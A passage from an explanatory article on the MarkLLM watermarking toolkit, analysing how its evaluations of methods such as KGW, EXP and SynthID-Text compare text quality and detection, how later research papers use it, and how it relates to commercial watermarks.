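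EXP should have lower perplexity than KGW, because it preserves the model's probabilities on average, whereas KGW pushes the model towards words it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. It is unclear why EXP's perplexity isn't lower. Using a single key can make EXP's output repetitive, but repetition lowers perplexity, so it can't explain the result.

The sampling settings are a more likely cause. According to Hugging Face's *Generation* documentation, the Transformers generation function keeps only the 50 most probable tokens at each step unless the user or the model's configuration changes that number. KGW-family methods use this function, but the Christ family had no such filter until July 2024, two months after the first version of the MarkLLM paper. The EXP settings printed in the paper don't include one. If EXP drew from all 32,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, it would occasionally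 have picked tokens that the other methods could not.

A few such words would be enough to explain the gap in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so the step from 13.55 to 19.60 corresponds to an increase of 0.37 in that average. Replacing one token in twenty with a token about 1,600 times less probable would produce the same increase. EXP-Edit's log diversity, which is higher when a text repeats fewer word sequences, is consistent with this explanation. It is 9.05, compared with 8.52 for the human-written pages and 7.99 for KGW. Drawing tokens without a filter would be expected to make text both unusually varied and unusually surprising.

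This explanation is an inference, because Pan and colleagues list the settings of the watermarks and the evaluation tools but not the sampling settings for these runs. Generating unmarked Llama-7B text with and without the filter would test it directly. If the unfiltered text also has a perplexity near 20, the watermark is not the cause.

Perplexity is a limited measure even with a fair baseline, because dull or repetitive text can score well. *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation Due to LLM Watermarking* argues that simple perplexity and diversity measures can miss important weaknesses. It proposes instead having a language model judge texts by specific guidelines and using a classifier to distinguish watermarked from unwatermarked texts.

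The code and translation tests have a more suitable baseline, because their baseline scores of 43 and 31.8 must come from the models' unmarked output. Human-written answers would score higher, since HumanEval, the set of programming problems, comes with correct solutions, and a human reference translation compared with itself would get a perfect BLEU score of 100.

For code, Pan and colleagues used StarCoder and measured pass@1, the number of problems solved on the first attempt. KGW's drop from 43 to 34 could be chance, because with 100 problems the standard error of the difference is about seven. EXP's drop to 20 is too large for chance to explain. But the filter may matter here too, since one stray token can break a program. If each token had a 1% chance of being stray, only 37% of 100-token programs would be free of stray tokens. The score of 20 is therefore poor evidence that EXP itself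 is unsuited to code.

The translation test used NLLB-200, a Meta translation model, on German and English text. The BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, fell by 3.6 points for KGW and 5.7 for Unigram. EXP and EXP-Edit have no result because MarkLLM's versions of them did not work with this type of model. KGW, EWD and SWEET all score 28.242. That makes sense for KGW and EWD, but SWEET leaves predictable tokens unmarked, so at least some of its translations should have been different. The match is worth checking if the test is rerun.

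GPT-4 also compared marked translations with unmarked ones and preferred the marked version 30% to 33% of the time. If GPT-4 had to choose a winner each time, two equally good sets would each win about half the comparisons, so the watermarks seem to have made the translations worse. How much worse is less clear, because allowing ties would also push the win rate below 50%. The differences between methods are too small to interpret. KGW and EWD, which mark text the same way and had the same BLEU score, won 31% and 30% of their comparisons.

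## Use in research and relation to commercial watermarks

Researchers who propose a new watermark have to compare it with existing ones, known as baselines. MarkLLM includes ready-to-run code for many baselines, so researchers don't have to reimplement them. Some also use its scoring code, and others study how its existing watermarks affect a particular kind of text.

### Baselines and scores for new methods

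Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed PMark, a watermark for whole sentences, and built ten baselines on MarkLLM's code, including KGW, UPV, SIR, EXP and SemStamp. The model writes 64 candidates for the next sentence. The program represents each candidate's meaning as a vector, as SemStamp does, and ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors match a secret direction. The watermark key determines whether the upper or lower half is kept. After four rounds, each with a different direction, four candidates remain, and the program picks one at random. Each round keeps exactly half, so every candidate has the same chance of selection when averaged over random keys.

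PMark's detector makes four checks per sentence, while SemStamp's makes one. If ten sentences pass every check, the z-score is 6.3 with four checks per sentence and 3.2 with one. On news-like web text generated by Mistral-7B and paraphrased by GPT-3.5, PMark's detector found 95.2% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 69.2% for SemStamp and 54.2% for KGW. Three of PMark's authors also worked on MarkLLM, so this is not use of the toolkit by an independent group.

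A baseline's score can vary greatly between tests, even with the same code. In the PMark tests on summaries of book chapters, the detector found all KGW texts from both Mistral-7B and OPT-1.3B. After a small paraphrasing model called Pegasus rewrote the texts, the detector found 84.2% of those from Mistral-7B but only 1.4% of those from OPT-1.3B. Such a large gap suggests something unusual about the OPT texts and makes them a poor basis for ranking methods.

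PMark did much worse in a later test. In *SAMARK*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite whole paragraphs, which allows it to reorder and merge sentences, while PMark relies on each sentence staying in its place. On web text from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, PMark's detection rate was 40.0%, compared with 78.6% for SAMark, which ties the mark to each sentence's own meaning. The model and the paraphraser also differed from the earlier test, so sentence order may not explain all of PMark's fall from 95.2%. *SAMARK* took most of its baselines and several editing attacks from MarkLLM but ran SemStamp and PMark with their authors' code. A paper that cites MarkLLM for its baselines may therefore still mix implementations.

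*AGMark* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also used the toolkit for scoring. Its watermark is for models that describe images. At each step it moves words that fit the relevant part of the image onto the green list, which makes the watermark less likely to lead the model to mention objects that aren't there. The detector needs the original image and prompt, while KGW's needs only the text.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy with MarkLLM's evaluator under the "best" rule, which chooses the cut-off from the test scores. On one set of images, KGW scored 99.75% and AGMark 99.50%, a difference of two descriptions if the test had 400 watermarked and 400 unwatermarked ones. They also report the AUC, which is the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. The "best" rule can't inflate the AUC because the AUC doesn't use a cut-off.

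The comparison with SynthID-Text may understate the quality of the text it produces in normal use. The models in the test always chose the most probable token, but SynthID-Text preserves a model's probabilities only when the model draws tokens at random.

### A study of medical text

*Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede et al., 2025), a study from the University of Central Florida, examines whether watermarks make medical text less accurate. Names of diseases and drugs are often predictable from the context, and a watermark that pushes the model away from the predictable word may make it produce the wrong name. The researchers ran KGW, SWEET, DiPmark and EXP-Edit from MarkLLM with the default settings.

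The study used three models adapted to medicine: Meditron-7B for most of the work, and BioMistral-7B and MedLlama-3-8B for comparison. Each model continued 200 passages of health advice from their first 30 words, answered 200 short health questions, and condensed patients' long questions into short ones.

GPT-4o compared watermarked and unwatermarked outputs and scored each from 1 to 5 on three measures. Coherence meant clear, understandable language. Relevance meant keeping to the prompt and covering the essentials, but for the summaries GPT-4o looked for missing information instead. Factual accuracy meant not introducing wrong or unrelated medical terms absent from a reference text.

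Averaged over the tasks and watermarks, relevance fell by 12.42%, coherence by 11.58% and factual accuracy by 11.09%. EXP-Edit did the most damage, lowering all three measures by 34% to 37% when Meditron continued passages. Accuracy fell least on average, and the three averages are close together, so they give little support to Hastuti and colleagues' conclusion that factual damage is often worse than the loss of coherence. The results better support the finding that, in a particular case, text can lose accuracy by an amount that a fluency test would not reveal. When Meditron answered questions with SWEET, for example, relevance fell by 13.7% and coherence by 6.2%.

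The team also combined the measures into one score:

FWS = 0.4 × (relevance + factual accuracy) + 0.2 × coherence

Four graduate students and two medical practitioners rated a sample of the KGW answers to check GPT-4o's scores. The correlation between their combined scores and GPT-4o's was 0.84, and it was still 0.81 when the formula gave more weight to coherence. For factual accuracy alone it was 0.61, the lowest of the three measures, so GPT-4o was least reliable on what matters most in medicine.

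A separate program looked for disease names that were absent from the reference text and far from it in meaning. The rate of these errors rose by 3.1% with KGW and 3.2% with SWEET, but by only 0.6% with DiPmark. In one case, turning on KGW added a mention of amphetamine to a passage about the decongestant pseudoephedrine.

Missing top-k filtering, rather than the watermark itself, may explain EXP-Edit's poor results. Its continuations from Meditron had a perplexity of 26.6, compared with 9.7 for unmarked text and 12.6 for KGW. EXP-Edit's perplexity was also unexpectedly high in MarkLLM's own 2024 test, probably because top-k filtering was missing there.

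### Default settings and unequal strength

The larger problem with the medical study is that watermarks are not equally strong at their default settings. The table shows results for the question-answering task. The true positive rate (TPR) is measured at a cut-off that no unmarked text passed, and the drop is in GPT-4o's score for factual accuracy.

| Watermark | TPR, Meditron | Accuracy drop, Meditron | TPR, MedLlama | Accuracy drop, MedLlama |
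|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.995 | 4.8% | 0.620 | 3.7% |
| SWEET | 1.000 | 7.5% | 0.890 | 11.9% |
| DiPmark | 0.975 | 8.1% | 0.550 | 5.3% |
| EXP-Edit | 0.965 | 16.3% | 0.020 | 6.3% |

On MedLlama, SWEET's detector found 89% of the marked answers, while EXP-Edit's found 2%. EXP-Edit appears to do about half as much harm as SWEET, but this compares a working watermark with one that is barely detectable. MedLlama's text is more predictable than Meditron's, so a keyed draw has fewer choices to influence, which would reduce both the harm and the signal.

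These TPRs exaggerate some of the gaps, because one unmarked text with an unusually high score can raise the cut-off above the scores of most watermarked texts. On Meditron's summaries, EXP-Edit had a TPR of only 0.015 despite an AUC of 0.949. The AUCs for MedLlama's answers are less sensitive to such outliers but still differ, at 0.990 for KGW and 0.824 for EXP-Edit.

The same problem would arise if someone tested KGW twice, with δ = 1 and δ = 2, and presented the runs as two methods. The text would be better with δ = 1, and more of it would pass the cut-off with δ = 2, but these results would not show which method is better because both runs use the same one.

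In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing watermarks at equal strength, which they defined as the true positive rate (TPR). They searched for settings of γ and δ that brought every method to the same strength on a given model, then fixed those settings and compared text quality and false alarms. They tested four watermarks this way on two chat models, at strengths of 0.70 and 0.95.

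At 0.95, the four watermarks cut Llama-2-7B-chat's average score over nine tasks by 60% to 68%. The watermarks still differed on individual tasks, with losses on short factual questions ranging from 24% to 72%.

These large losses partly result from how Tu and colleagues matched the methods. They set watermark strength by the average over all tasks, including some whose reference answers have fewer than about three words. Detecting a watermark in such short answers takes an extreme setting, which then also applies to long answers. On open-ended instructions, the detectors found over 99% of watermarked texts, but GPT-4 rated the watermarked model above an older OpenAI model at most about 1% of the time, compared with 54.7% without a watermark. Matching strength on long answers would be better for users who care about those.

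Li and colleagues used a looser rule for AGMark. They kept most of MarkLLM's default settings but tuned δ until each method had an AUC of at least 99%. This rules out very weak marks but does not make the methods equally detectable. On one model, KGW had an AUC of 99.99% and VLA-Mark, another watermark for image descriptions, had 99.13%. Out of 10,000 pairs of marked and unmarked texts, the marked text would fail to score higher about once with KGW and 87 times with VLA-Mark. KGW might have reached 99% with a smaller δ and produced better text, so the test may understate the text quality KGW can achieve.

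Comparing watermarks at a target detection rate below the maximum is more informative. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, compared six watermarks at true positive rates of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98, each at a 1% false positive rate. They used public implementations or wrote their own, and their reference list doesn't include MarkLLM, so their numbers are not MarkLLM results. But the comparison shows how much each method reduces factual accuracy at the same detection rate, which the medical study left open.

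Each model answered 1,000 questions with and without a watermark, using a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. The questions covered numbers, dates, names or codes, and descriptions in equal parts. The net loss is the number of answers that were right without the watermark but wrong with it, minus the number that were wrong without it but right with it. The table gives this loss for Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage of all questions.

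| Watermark | Loss at TPR 0.50 | Loss at TPR 0.90 | Loss at TPR 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.1% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| SWEET | 2.3% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| DiPmark | 0.7% | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0% | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| SynthID-style | 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

Watermark strength matters at least as much here as the choice of method. KGW at a TPR of 0.50 reduces accuracy less than SynthID-style watermarking at 0.90, although KGW reduces it more whenever their TPRs match. A comparison at default settings could therefore have favored either method. The methods ranked similarly on a Mistral and a Qwen model.

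Ye and colleagues trace the errors to two effects. The watermark can change a factual word directly, for example by replacing one date with another. It can also change earlier words, after which the model attends less to the passage containing the facts. When they stopped the watermark from altering the scores of factual words, KGW's loss at a TPR of 0.90 fell from 12.9% to 2.4%. Restoring the model's attention to the passage reduced it further, to 0.9%.

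The losses are probably near the upper end of what users would see. Answers copied from a passage are very predictable, so KGW must bias token choice strongly to leave a detectable watermark. At a TPR of 0.90, it raised perplexity from 1.45 to 12.98. In more open-ended writing, a much weaker bias would be enough.

The Gumbel-max result is harder to explain. Gumbel-max is the rule behind EXP, so over many keys it should correct as many answers as it spoils. The net loss of 3.7% could come from the particular key or from whatever the researchers changed to raise the detection rate, since Gumbel-max has no δ to increase.

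MarkLLM users can match the strength of different watermarking methods by running the detection script with `target_fpr` set to 0.01 for several values of δ, on the model and task they care about, and keeping the settings that give each method a TPR of about 0.90. If every method is already at 1.00, users will see the differences by testing shorter texts. For methods without δ, such as EXP, it is often fairest to compare the length of text needed for detection.

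### Rival benchmarks and a sister toolkit

*Mark My Words* (2023), a benchmark by Julien Piet and colleagues, mainly measures how many tokens a detector needs, how good the marked text is, and how well the watermark survives tampering. Its tasks are book summaries, creative writing and news articles. Because a weak watermark takes more tokens to detect, the token count reveals its weakness even when the text quality is high.

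WaterBench has a wider range of tasks, from code completion to summaries of long meetings, and a fixed procedure for matching watermark strength. WaterBench and *Mark My Words* both specify what to test and how to compare the results. MarkLLM has far more watermarks (20, compared with WaterBench's four) and also has visualizers and editing tools, but users choose the task, settings and strength themselves. A researcher could combine the three by taking the watermarks from MarkLLM, the tasks from WaterBench and the token count from *Mark My Words*.

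The MarkLLM team has also built MarkDiffusion, a toolkit for watermarking images and video from diffusion models, which many image generators use. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026. Like MarkLLM, it has a common interface and tools for visualization and evaluation.

### Watermarks in commercial use

SynthID-Text, which Google uses to watermark text from its Gemini chatbot, is the clearest link between MarkLLM and a commercial service. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in October 2024, after a trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. MarkLLM added its own version within weeks.

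Research papers that report results for "SynthID" have usually tested a version like the one in MarkLLM on a small open model. In the PMark tests, for example, the detector found only 7.4% of Mistral-7B's SynthID-watermarked texts after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased them. This is evidence of a weakness in the method, but the detection rate for Gemini could be different because its model, settings and detector may all differ from those in the tests.

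Other companies and developers took up text watermarking in 2026. Anthropic made an announcement on watermarking in August. In September, Rialland and colleagues presented a Gumbel-max implementation for vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models to many users at once. Their implementation lets organizations that run their own models watermark output in everyday use, whereas MarkLLM is mainly for experiments. In December, Mistral introduced Keyrings, with a detector called TextOrca, and reported detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

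Mistral's false positive rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% common in research. Among 900 human-written essays, a detector would wrongly flag about one at 0.1% and nine at 1%. MarkLLM's 2024 experiment was too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.1%, so its near-perfect true positive rates do not show that the older methods are better than Mistral's.

MarkLLM's open code does not let an outsider detect a company's watermark, because the code shows how to use a key but does not include the company's key. Suppose a company marks a 200-token text with KGW, and 160 of the tokens are green under its key. With another key and γ = 0.5, MarkLLM's detector will count only about 100 green tokens, and the text will look unmarked. EXP and SynthID-Text also depend on the key, since a different key produces unrelated random numbers.

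Guessing the key is impractical if it is long enough. A 64-bit key has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Wrong keys would also produce false matches. At a cut-off of 4, about 3 wrong keys in 100,000 will flag a given text, so a search through a million keys would find around 30 apparent watermarks in a text that has none.

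To check text for a commercial watermark, an outsider needs the company that applied it to share the key, run the test on request or publish a separate detector, which UPV's design allows. A negative result from MarkLLM with the user's own key means only that the text lacks that user's watermark. It is not evidence that a person wrote the text or that it didn't come from Gemini or another commercial model.
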